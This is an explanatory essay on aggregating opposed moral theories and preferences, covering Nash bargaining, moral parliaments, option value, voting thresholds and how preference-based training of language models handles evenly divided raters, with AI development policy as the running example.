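Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the parliament with a formula. They treat theories as parties to a Nash bargain and raise each theory's gain to the power of the decision-maker's credence in it. The chosen option, which may be a lottery, maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × (u₃ − d₃)^p₃

Here u and d are a theory's scores with and without a deal, and p is the credence in it. As in bargains between people, nobody has to compare the theories' units. Splitting one theory into two identical copies doesn't change the result, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

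Suppose the default gives each theory its worst score, which is −10 for the two opposed theories and 0 for the moderate one. Each opposed theory then gains 10 from any lottery where *fast* and *pause* have equal chances. The moderate theory's gain rises with the chance of *conditional*, so the formula selects *conditional* with certainty unless the minister has more than 50% credence in one of the opposed theories. At 60% credence in the pro-acceleration theory, for example, the formula selects a 20% chance of *fast* and an 80% chance of *conditional*.

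If *fast* and *pause* were the only options and there were no moderate theory, the method would use a coin toss to choose between two equally probable, opposed theories. It therefore treats theories that cancel out as having equal claims to a chance of being followed, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness would let the minister pick either policy.

The choice of default is even harder to justify here than in politics. Theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a default in which each theory determines the choice with a probability equal to the credence in it. This default would have a value of 0 under both of the minister's opposed theories. Any deal that was better under one theory would be worse under the other, so every acceptable deal would have a product of zero and the formula couldn't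 rank them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever default makes the overall theory satisfactory. Philosophers often adjust theories to fit their judgments about cases, but here the adjustment could decide the case the minister needs help with.

Another problem is that the method's recommendation can depend on whether choices are considered separately or together. In another example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two theories that disagree about both choices. One gives most weight to the donation, and the other to the killing. If Jenny considers each choice separately, the method recommends tossing a coin for each, which has an expected score of 0 under both theories. If she considers them together, it recommends letting two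 die and giving the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer either way, provided the two issues are morally separate.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how Nash bargaining treats coin tosses. Many people who can't decide between a charity for the poor and a charity for animals want to split their donation. Nash bargaining can justify splitting it, but can also rate tossing a coin to decide which charity gets the whole sum as equally good. Few people who want to split their donation would be just as happy with the coin toss. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness in 2019.

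### Theories that own property

Lloyd thinks that splitting a donation is often right. In the main example, a banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change. Many people think the banker should divide the money 60–40, but maximising expected choiceworthiness usually sends all of it to one cause. Nash bargaining can support the 60–40 split, but not reliably. For instance, if the health theory is modelled as risk-averse, its share can fall to about half, because a cautious bargainer accepts less to avoid ending up with nothing.

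Lloyd's alternative gives each theory an imaginary agent that owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The agents can spend their shares, trade them or sign contracts, and the right action is the combined result of their choices. The banker's two agents have nothing to trade, so each gives its share to its own cause.

Opposed agents may waste their shares by cancelling out each other's spending. In one of Lloyd's cases, two equally probable theories are each represented by an agent with 50 units of money. Under the first theory, each unit spent on X scores 10, on Y 9 and on Z −10. The second theory reverses the scores for X and Z. If the first agent buys X and the second buys Z, the total under each theory is 500 − 500, or 0. If they sign a contract to spend everything on Y, the total under each is 900. Rebecca and Christopher made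 the same bargain over their donations, but here the two parties are parts of one person.

If the minister's opposed agents disagreed only about AI campaigns, and a dollar was equally effective on each side, they could make the same kind of deal. Without a deal, a minister with $100 million to spend on campaigns would give $40 million to each of two groups trying to defeat each other. If the two agents are exact opposites on every possible use of the money, no contract can make both better off. But neither would lose by giving its $40 million to the moderate agent's cause if the other did the same. Lloyd's method rules out any agreement that could be changed to help one agent without hurting another, so all $100 million would go to *conditional*.

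For a choice that can't be divided, the agents own lottery tickets instead of money. The minister's opposed agents have 40 tickets each, and they can agree to use all of them for *conditional* without changing either agent's expected score. If the credences were 45% and 35%, each agent could use 35 tickets this way. The pro-acceleration agent would use its other ten for *fast*, giving that option a 10% chance.

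The next table compares the methods. The variance is calculated over the three AI policies alone, and the Nash bargain starts from each theory's worst score.

| Method | Credences of 40%, 40% and 20% | Credences of 45%, 35% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | *conditional* | *fast* |
| My Favourite Theory | *fast* and *pause* tie | *fast* |
| Variance voting | *conditional* | *conditional* |
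| Moral parliament without deals | *fast* and *pause* tie | *fast* |
| Moral parliament if opponents switch in pairs | *conditional* | *conditional* |
| Nash bargaining | *conditional* | *conditional* |
| Property rights | *conditional* | *conditional* 90%, *fast* 10% |

Most of the methods let opposed theories cancel when they are equally probable, but they disagree about what happens when one is slightly more probable. Maximising expected choiceworthiness weights the strong theory's ten-point lead in credence by the theory's full strength, so the lead outweighs a mild theory with twenty points. Under Lloyd's method, the lead is worth only a 10% chance, however strong the theory is.

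This is also the main objection to Lloyd's approach. Nothing would change if the minister replaced the pro-caution theory with a version whose scores were all 100 times larger. Lloyd replies that the two versions don't differ in strength, because comparisons of strength make sense only within a theory. Anyone who finds this reply too extreme has a reason to prefer expected choiceworthiness despite its fanaticism.

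The approach is also complicated, since the agents can make contracts about future decisions. These contracts help with the problem of dividing up issues, because an agent can give way on one decision in return for control over a later one it cares about more. But the decision-maker must then predict which choices they will face. Lloyd replies that rival methods are complicated too, and leaves a simpler working version to future research.

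### Use in machines

Several researchers have tried to build such methods into software. In 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman applied moral uncertainty to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The research organisation Rethink Priorities built a moral parliament tool for dividing a budget among competing worldviews, and ran into the problem with defaults described earlier.

Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that a machine's credence in a moral theory should depend on the situation. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. It has 60% credence in a theory that judges each act by its consequences, and 40% in a theory that applies rules where they exist and otherwise predicts consequences. The first theory scores saving the insulin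 1 and saving the patient 0. The second scores them 4 and 3.

Both theories favour the left room, but the robot chooses the right one. The robot has little computing power, so its predictions are unreliable, and Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of any judgment that relies on them. Both theories rely on predictions about the left room, so their relative weights there stay at 60% and 40%. In the right room, the second theory instead follows a simple rule about saving lives, so its weight rises to 87%. The left room's expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.2, and the right room's is 0.87 × 3, or about 2.6.

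This violates the **weak Pareto principle**, which is the earlier condition about unanimous voters, applied here to theories. Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem affects a broad class of methods, including maximising expected choiceworthiness, if context can change the credences for each action freely enough. They don't regard it as a defect, and compare it to university admissions at Berkeley, where women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, because women were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

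The comparison explains how the result arises, but it doesn't show that the robot should go right. With any fixed pair of credences, the left room scores exactly one point higher. The right room scores higher only because the robot judges it mainly by a theory that gives high scores to both rooms, and judges the left room mainly by a theory that gives low scores to both. If the robot's predictions are unreliable, it would be more natural to revise the scores that depend on them and use the same credences for both rooms.

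Credences that vary by action would also stop exact opposites from cancelling. Suppose the pro-acceleration theory's score for *fast* relies on a doubtful forecast, so the minister halves that theory's weight when scoring *fast*. The weights become 25%, 50% and 25%, and *fast* scores −2.5, even though the two opposed theories still assign exactly opposite scores. *Pause* still scores 0.

A developer could instead use language models as the delegates in a moral parliament. But *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that identical models were more willing to harm a few people for the greater good after discussing moral dilemmas for six rounds than the same model was alone. The models didn't represent opposed theories, so delegates with fixed roles might behave differently. Still, the finding is a reason to check whether the discussion in a simulated parliament changes the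 minister's credences instead of only weighing them.

### Credences and votes

Szabo and Modgil use credences to represent the share of a population that supports each theory. The arithmetic may be the same, but 40% credence in a theory is a judgment about how likely it is to be true, whereas 40% of voters are people with a claim to be counted. If the minister hears a decisive argument against the pro-caution theory, they should cut their credence in it to almost nothing, but a government that heard the same argument couldn't cancel the votes of pro-caution voters.

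Moral theories also differ from citizens in how duplicates should count. Splitting a theory into ten versions that always agree shouldn't increase its influence, but ten citizens who always agree are still ten people and should each have a vote.

The minister's opposed theories answer the same question, and at most one can be right. This makes it easier to accept that they cancel out, as opposed pieces of evidence about a fact can. Overriding a theory also wrongs nobody. But two citizens who want opposite policies may both be right about what is at stake for them, and the one who loses may be owed an explanation or some protection.

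Two camps can share power fairly by taking turns, because each gets something it has a claim to, but a minister who alternates between two moral theories isn't being fair to anyone. Lloyd points out that moral errors don't average out over repeated choices the way luck does over repeated bets on a die, because a theory that is right about one choice is right about every choice of exactly the same kind.

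Unlike a vote counter, the minister also has a reason to keep investigating. Lloyd considers how much an infallible oracle would be worth to a morally uncertain person. Without one, the minister's best policy has an expected score of 0.2. If an oracle revealed the true theory first, the expected score would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 1, or 8.2. So when the opposed theories cancel, finding out which theory is right is worth up to 8 points, forty times the expected score without the oracle. In an election, an oracle might change some people's minds, but it couldn't reveal that one of two equal camps was the whole electorate.

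A minister might have only 5% credence in a moral view that 40% of citizens hold. When voting as a private citizen, the minister should give that view 5% weight. But if the government has promised to decide by counting everyone's preferences, those citizens are entitled to 40% of the votes, however unlikely the minister thinks their view is.

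## Reasons to weight one side more than the other

A government can let everyone vote and still give some views less weight than others. It might discount a preference because of its content, for example when people support a policy only because it will hurt someone. It might also favour one direction because mistakes in the other are harder to correct, since a government can lift a pause but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Discounting some people's preferences stops their votes from cancelling opposed ones, but some rules can favour caution and still let opposed votes cancel.

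### Excluding malice

Bernard Williams pointed out that if most people in a country find the mere presence of a small minority unpleasant, a government that adds up everyone's satisfaction may have to conclude that it should remove the minority. If removal would cost each of ten people 1,000 points and please everyone else by one point each, it would increase total satisfaction whenever there are more than 10,000 other people. Some utilitarians answer that real hatred is never intense enough to produce this result. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that it needn't be intense if enough people share it. Only giving hatred zero weight solves the problem, because at any positive weight a large enough majority could still outweigh the ten. At a tenth of the normal weight, for example, a million people would.

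The economist John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, argued in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that some preferences should get no weight. He first replaces people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He then excludes any preference that comes from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if it survives this correction. In his view, utilitarians help people out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, though "not with his whole personality", so his other preferences still count.

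If a spiteful voter and a well-meaning voter cast opposed ballots, excluding the spiteful ballot means the other is no longer cancelled. In the running example, *fast* beats *pause* 55 to 45. Suppose 11 of the *fast* voters chose it only because they hope AI will ruin people they despise. Without those 11, *pause* wins 45 to 44.

Few real voters are likely to be so spiteful. Harsanyi thought that people of goodwill disagree about moral and political questions mainly because they make different predictions about the future. Much of the dispute over AI is of this kind, and excluding malicious preferences would not help settle it.

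### Preferences about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude much more. He distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets for themselves, from **external preferences**, about what other people get. In an example that Chang quotes, a white applicant might support keeping black students out of a law school. His preference is personal if he holds it because it improves his own chances, and external if he holds it because he has contempt for black people. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting.

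Suppose Ann and Ben both need the last place in a trial of an AI-designed drug. The place is worth 10 points to each of them, so their claims are equal. But Ann has three friends who would each be 2 points happier if she got it. If the friends' preferences count, Ann wins by 16 points to 10, and Ben loses because fewer people care about him. This counts Ann's interest once for her and again through her friends. Three people who disliked Ben would have the same effect.

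The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody is counted twice, because each friend has one preference about the drug trial and ignoring it would undercount the friends. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, because it fits only if the friends' preferences shouldn't count.

Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase as a summary of his argument. He also conceded that Hart would have a point if the friends were casting votes, since someone who gives their only vote to Ann has nothing left if an official throws it out. Preferences in a utilitarian total are different because Ann's friends can also have preferences about their own lives, which still count in full if their preferences about Ann are excluded. This is a good reply to Hart, but it means his argument gives little support to discarding ballots in a vote on AI policy, where each person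 has only one.

Dworkin had a stronger argument against counting some external preferences. Utilitarianism is attractive largely because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. A Nazi wants Jews to get less of what they want because they are Jews. If a utilitarian government works to satisfy that wish, it promotes a theory that contradicts its own reason for counting wishes.

Chang doesn't think this is strictly a contradiction, since a government could reject a theory and still care how its believers feel. But Chang agrees that the position would be odd, because the right policy would then depend on how popular the false theory was. Chang's main worry is that Dworkin's argument excludes too much. It would rule out wishes based on any theory of justice other than utilitarianism, including egalitarian ones, and it would also rule out some harmless convictions. If environmentalists get satisfaction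 from recycling because they think it is right, a government that ignored this satisfaction would see only wasted effort and have a reason to make them stop.

AI policy raises the same problem, because many people in both camps may be thinking of others. Suppose 35 of the 45 pro-acceleration voters expect to gain personally, and the other ten want sick strangers to get better treatments. In the pro-caution camp, 15 people fear for their own jobs and 30 want to protect other people's children. If external preferences don't count, the 45–45 tie becomes a 35–15 win for *fast*, and the pro-caution camp loses because more of its members are thinking of others. A narrower rule that excluded only preferences based on hostility, or on the belief that some people matter less than others, would preserve the tie.

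### Who decides what to exclude

Robert Goodin, a political theorist whom Chang also discusses, calls the removal of objectionable preferences "laundering". A government can refuse to count certain wishes, or it can count them all and restrict the outcome, as a constitution does when it forbids certain laws whatever the majority wants. Goodin prefers the first approach, partly because a government that weighs people's wish to humiliate a minority has already insulted that minority, even if a court later blocks the policy.

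Goodin tries to justify laundering preferences by appealing to people's own wishes as far as possible. An addict may crave a drug but wish the craving would go away, so a government that ignores the craving still respects what the addict wants. People also launder their own preferences in public debate, where they have to give reasons that others might accept and so tend to keep selfish or spiteful ones to themselves.

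For a vote on AI, restricting the outcome seems safer than discarding ballots. To exclude malicious votes, an official would have to know why each person voted as they did, which a secret ballot doesn't reveal. An official with the power to exclude them could also reverse the result of the running example by declaring 11 people malicious. The pro-caution camp may suspect its opponents of greed, and the pro-acceleration camp may suspect its opponents of wanting to hold back competitors. Neither motive is malice, but an angry opponent could easily mistake either one for it. A law against policies that deliberately target a group of people would prevent the worst results without anyone having to judge voters' motives.

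Developers who want an AI system to follow society's values have to make similar choices. As Baum points out, they can't exclude violent psychopaths without deciding who counts as one, and ideas about madness have changed greatly over time. Deciding whose views count is an ethical choice, even if they include everyone. About a quarter of people are under 15, and elections routinely leave children out.

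Future generations are a harder case, because they could vastly outnumber everyone alive and someone would have to speak for them. Both AI camps would claim to speak for them, the pro-caution camp arguing that future people need humanity to survive and the pro-acceleration camp arguing that they would be better off if progress came sooner. Giving future people votes would therefore make the dispute more consequential without settling it, unless someone had already chosen which camp should cast those votes.

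### Making it easier to block than to act

Other proposals favour one side regardless of people's motives. Yudkowsky (2004) suggests in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The AI would work out everyone's wishes in a similar way, though with far bigger corrections, and act where those wishes agree.

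This might remove the opposition between the two AI camps before anyone counted their preferences. If the camps have the same values and disagree only about the risk, they would agree once they knew the facts. If they still disagreed, their wishes would not cohere, and the AI would have no mandate to follow either camp.

Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. If extrapolation led other people to the same view, most of us would probably prefer their original values.

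For Yudkowsky, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. If that means their total strength is equal, each person in the smaller group must count six times as much as each person in the larger one. But weighting by strength would help a passionate minority in either camp.

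Yudkowsky also argues that preventing something specific should take less agreement than bringing something specific about: "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

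The rule supports *pause* less than it may seem to, because it requires little agreement only for prohibitions that rule out a narrow range of futures. Banning one dangerous kind of experiment would qualify. Stopping all AI development would rule out a very wide range, including every future in which AI soon cures a major disease, so it should need much broader agreement. *Fast* could also close off many futures if it led to a catastrophe. The rule therefore suits narrow bans better than either camp's preferred policy.

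Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky reconsiders putting these rules into the AI's initial design. They might make that design too hard to change, because people who wanted to abandon compromise would have to compromise on how to do it. Yudkowsky comes to see the rules mainly as ones humanity might adopt later, for a world it would like to live in.

Ordinary voting rules can cause the same trouble. If it takes 65% of voters to change an AI law, and also 65% to change that requirement, then 64% of voters can't get rid of a threshold they all consider too high. But if a simple majority can change the threshold, it can pass any law it likes by first voting to lower the threshold and then voting for the law. One way to limit the damage is to make the threshold expire after a few years unless a majority renews it.

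### The value of waiting

Economists have a more exact argument for caution. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, considered projects that damage the natural environment and showed that postponing an irreversible project can be right even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the reasoning with two periods and a project that nobody can undo. That project could equally be the release of an AI system.

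Suppose a government can let a developer release a powerful system now or make the developer wait a year. If the system is safe (a 75% chance), releasing it now is worth 10. If it is harmful (a 25% chance), releasing it is worth −20, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Waiting reduces the value of a safe system to 8, but a year of tests will show whether the system is safe.

| Decision | Expected value |
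|---|---|
| Never release it | 0 |
| Release it now | 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release it | 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 20 = 1 |
| Wait, test it, and release it only if it is safe | 0.75 × 8 = 6 |

If the choice were between now and never, the government should allow the release. But waiting and testing is worth more than twice as much. Traeger divides the 6 points into two parts. One point comes from being able to release the system later even if nobody learns anything, which Traeger calls the simple option value. The other five come from learning, and economists call them the **quasi-option value**. Acting now is right only if

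net value of acting now > quasi-option value + simple option value

Here 2.5 is less than 5 + 1, so the government should wait. A related measure from finance compares the value of the best decision when waiting is possible with the value of the best one when the choice is now or never. By that measure, being able to wait is worth 6 − 2.5, or 3.5.

The same rule can favour releasing the system now. If the chance of harm were 5%, releasing now would be worth 8.5 and waiting to test would be worth 7.6. If the chance of harm were 25% but a year's delay reduced the value of a safe system to 3, waiting would be worth 2.25, which is also less than releasing now.

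The OECD, which publishes guidance on weighing costs and benefits, stresses that the argument for waiting also requires a chance to learn. If nobody tests the system during the year, waiting is worth 1 point and the government should release it now. A pause with no research programme is therefore hard to defend on these grounds. Some faults may appear only when people use a system, so a small trial might teach more than a complete halt.

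Even when waiting is best, pro-caution votes shouldn't necessarily count for more. A voter who puts the risk at 25% and understands the argument will already vote to wait. If the government gives that vote extra weight because the harm is irreversible, it counts the irreversibility twice. Extra weight might help if voters overlooked the value of waiting, perhaps because the ballot offered only *fast* and a permanent ban. But the government could fix that more directly by adding "wait a year and test" to the ballot, and some of the pro-acceleration camp might vote for it.

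### When one developer is enough

Caution is also at a disadvantage when each party decides for itself. Suppose ten developers have each discovered the same technique, and any one could publish it. Publication would do more harm than good, but each developer has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking the opposite. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

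Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the **unilateralist's curse**. All ten developers may be careful and well-meaning, but if the most optimistic one publishes, the other nine can't cancel the effect by holding back. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people in this position should defer to the group to some extent, for example by taking a vote. A developer who can't consult the others could still ask why nobody else has published.

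If at least six of the ten developers had to agree, the chance of a harmful publication would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. The real chance would be higher because developers read the same research and often make the same mistakes, but a vote would still help if their errors differed at all.

The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for developers to decide together. It is a much weaker reason to give caution extra weight once they do, because in a majority vote the most optimistic developer no longer decides alone. Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If publication would be beneficial and each of ten developers independently had a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it harmful, at least one would block it about 65% of the time.

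### What delay costs

The pro-acceleration camp can reply that waiting also does irreversible harm. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If treatments that would prevent 1% of those deaths arrived a year later because of a one-year pause, about 600,000 people would die who could have lived longer, and reversing the policy wouldn't bring them back.

But the same arithmetic can support a pause. About eight billion people are alive, so a pause that led to 600,000 deaths would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. Even if the delayed treatments would have prevented every death for a year, a reduction of 0.75 percentage points would offset those deaths. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds, at least for people who think it matters whether those generations exist.

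This calculation assumes that a pause makes extinction less likely. If careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on in another country, the pause might make extinction more likely, and the 600,000 deaths would have brought no benefit. A pause may also be hard to end, because researchers find other jobs and officials get used to their powers. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too.

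Keeping AI development at its current speed doesn't avoid the problem, since that speed may be too fast or too slow. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for bias towards the status quo. Under this test, anyone who thinks it would be bad either to slow AI down or to speed it up needs to explain why the current speed is best. There may be an explanation, such as the disruption caused by changing course, but the current speed depends on things like investors' budgets and the supply of chips, and nobody chose it for the public's benefit.

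It is also unclear which camp benefits when a country makes it harder for its government to act. If companies may build whatever the law doesn't forbid, parliament has to act to impose a pause, so the pro-acceleration camp benefits. The pro-caution camp benefits if companies need a licence for each new model, because regulators then have to act before development can continue. A country could therefore switch which camp it favours just by changing whether companies need a licence.

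### Thresholds and required leads

Suppose a country decides that *pause* should be the default and that *fast* should need more than a bare majority to replace it. If the country sets a percentage threshold, such as 65% of the votes, opposed pairs won't cancel, as the two-thirds rule showed. *Fast* passes by two votes to one (67%), but adding one voter to each side makes it three to two (60%), and it fails.

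The country could instead require *fast* to win by a certain number of votes. An opposed pair doesn't change the lead, so it still cancels. The table compares several rules for the running example, first with only the ten uncommitted voters, who all prefer *fast* to *pause*, and then with all hundred.

| What *fast* needs | Result at 10–0 | Result at 55–45 |
|---|---|---|
| More votes than *pause* | *fast* | *fast* |
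| 65% of the votes | *fast* | *pause* |
| More votes, if each vote for *pause* counts as 1.25 | *fast* | *pause*, by 56.25 to 55 |
| A lead of at least eight votes | *fast* | *fast* |

So a country can favour caution and still accept that opposed votes cancel. But the required lead can violate the Pareto condition that an option everyone prefers should win. If only seven people voted and they all wanted *fast*, they couldn't have it.

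The required lead must also suit the size of the electorate, since a lead of eight votes is negligible among a hundred million. But if the country sets the lead at 30% of the votes cast, the rule is the same as the 65% threshold, because 65 − 35 = 30, and opposed pairs no longer cancel. The country can avoid this by basing the required lead on the number of registered voters. With a million people on the register, it might require a lead of 100,000, and two opposed people who decided at the last minute to vote would make no difference to the result.

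A required lead makes the most sense when voters are trying to answer a factual question, such as whether going fast is safe. Suppose the odds are even before anyone votes, and each voter judges independently and is right with probability 0.6. Opposed votes then cancel as evidence, and each vote in the lead multiplies the odds by 1.5. If wrongly going fast is 20 times as bad as wrongly pausing, the country should go fast only if the odds that it is safe are better than 20 to 1. A lead of seven votes gives odds of about 17 to 1, and a lead of eight gives about 26 to 1. Votes of 8–0 and 54–46 give the same odds because the lead is eight in both.

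This assumes that the country knows how reliable its voters are. If a thousand people split 504 to 496, they are almost certainly not independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, because such judges would split about 600 to 400. The close result suggests that the voters know less than the country assumed, and that the country should trust their eight-vote lead less than an 8–0 vote. A percentage threshold accounts for this, but only roughly.

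When people disagree about values, a percentage threshold is harder to justify. An opposed pair of votes adds one loser whichever policy wins, so the larger number of losers in a close vote is no reason to prefer the default. To justify the threshold, the country would have to argue that overruling people by changing the law is worse than overruling them by keeping it, perhaps because they have made plans that depend on it. If the country is only concerned that one kind of mistake is worse than the other, it can require a lead instead, which still lets opposed votes cancel.

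## What model training does with opposed judgments

A country can decide in advance how big a lead *fast* needs to replace the default. When developers train a model on people's judgments, the default is the base model, meaning the model before this training. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that how far divided raters move a model from this default depends on formulas designed with a single typical user in mind.

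### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for help with a risky chemistry experiment. Answer A helps and answer B refuses, and a developer fits a reward model to raters' choices between them. The developer would usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a rater chooses A are e raised to the difference in reward, A's minus B's. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of A.

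Each comparison adds a loss of

ln(1 + e^−(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer))

and fitting means finding the rewards with the lowest total loss. If the raters split evenly and the gap is 0, the average loss is 0.69. Raising A's reward by 1 cuts the loss to 0.31 for raters who chose A but increases it to 1.31 for the others, which averages 0.81. The best gap is therefore 0. If 60% choose A, the best gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

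The developer then trains the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the goal as maximising

expected reward − (1/β) × divergence from the base model

Divergence measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the base model's, and β is the **tilt strength**, which controls how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If training works perfectly, the result is

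odds of A over B = odds in the base model × e^(β × reward gap)

The table shows how often a model gives answer A after training if the base model gave A 30% of the time and B the rest.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | A's share at tilt strength 1 | A's share at tilt strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 34% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 96% |

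When raters split evenly, their judgments cancel and the model stays exactly where it started, however hard the developer trains it. That default then determines the outcome, just as current law determines whether *fast* or *pause* happens if no votes are left to count. The base model has usually learned from a huge body of text and then from example answers, so its 30% reflects what people happened to write and which examples the developer chose.

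In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested two small models and found that the base model usually gave one of two answers nearly all the probability. They suspect that length is partly the reason, because a model calculates an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of each word or piece of a word, which makes longer answers much less likely. If the base model gives A only 1% of the time, a 60% majority for A raises its share to 1.5% at tilt strength 1 and 37% at tilt strength 10.

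Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for training that almost eliminates a minority's preferred answer. The penalty for departing from the base model can cause this when the base model strongly favours one answer. Removing the penalty doesn't help, because a model trained only to maximise reward would always give the majority's answer, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so that an answer preferred by 60% of raters is given 60% of the time and an even split among raters produces an even mixture of answers. Applying the bonus to all answers made one of the two models produce gibberish, so they limited it to answers that were reasonably likely under the base model. This reduced the mismatch between the reward model's preferences and the trained model's by 29% for one model and 41% for the other.

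Under the standard method, opposed raters don't fully cancel when other raters are present. If ten raters all prefer A, the best-fitting reward gap has no upper limit, and the model should almost always give A. Adding 45 opposed pairs makes the split 55–45 and cuts the gap to 0.20. A still has the higher reward, but at tilt strength 1 the model gives A only 34% of the time. The result therefore depends on the percentage of raters who prefer A, not just on their lead of ten.

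Many developers avoid this by taking a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, this amounts to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. If enough people judge each pair, opposed raters cancel completely, because the label is the same at 51–49 as at 10–0. But for the same reason, the reward model cannot distinguish a divisive answer from one that everybody likes.

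### Rewards when there are several answers

With more than two answers, the standard method resembles the Borda count. The survey proves that the rewards rank the answers by Borda score if the developer knows what share of raters prefers each answer to each other answer and the reward model can give every answer any score. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The mathematics dates to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to language models in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

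If the hundred voters rated three answers, one each recommending *fast*, *conditional* and *pause*, the rewards would be about 0 for *fast*, 0.13 for *conditional* and −0.13 for *pause*. After training, a base model that had given the three answers equally often would recommend *conditional* 38% of the time at tilt strength 1 and 75% at tilt strength 10.

Halpern and colleagues note that a Borda-like method favours widely acceptable answers over polarising ones. Suppose a user asks for a joke to open a speech, and the candidates are an edgy joke, a mild joke and a dull remark. Of 100 raters, 55 rank them in that order, while 45 find the edgy joke offensive and rank the mild joke first, the dull remark second and the edgy joke last. The edgy joke beats a random alternative 55% of the time and the mild joke does so 72.5% of the time, so the mild joke gets the higher reward even though 55 raters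 prefer the edgy one.

Critics of the Borda count object that it rewards blandness. That may be right here if the 45 are badly offended and the 55 only slightly disappointed, but the reward model's training data contain no direct evidence of how strongly either group feels. As in any Borda election, the result also depends on which other options are included. Without the dull remark, the edgy joke would get the higher reward, because the 55 outnumber the 45.

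The result can also depend on how many versions of each answer are among the candidates. With nine nearly identical versions of the edgy joke, each would score 51% and the mild joke 50.5%. Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, so this could easily happen. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as close.

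Raters could exploit the method too. If 36 of the 55 claimed to prefer the dull remark to the mild joke, the edgy joke would win by 110 Borda points to 109. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport, and *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats designing procedures that withstand such misreporting as part of the alignment problem. One such procedure picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody gains by lying under this procedure, at least if people's utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. If there were two equal camps, each would have an even chance of getting its way.

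Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because they have to generalise to answers nobody has rated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues show that this can let a dispute override a unanimous preference. In their example, two camps rank six answers in nearly opposite orders but agree that one answer is slightly better than another. The reward model scores answers by weighting two features, and the weights that best fit the camps' dispute over the other answers put the agreed pair in the wrong order. Taking a majority vote on each pair first doesn't solve this, because in this setting every rule that uses only majority preferences can fail in the same way. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that always respects unanimity, but it is more complicated than ordinary training.

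### What an even split can hide

An even split can come from two camps with strong views or from people who barely care. The strength of raters' views is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model. In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthy families. The wealthy applicants slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which help poor students pay for college, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. This benefits the majority a little and could harm the poorer students a great deal.

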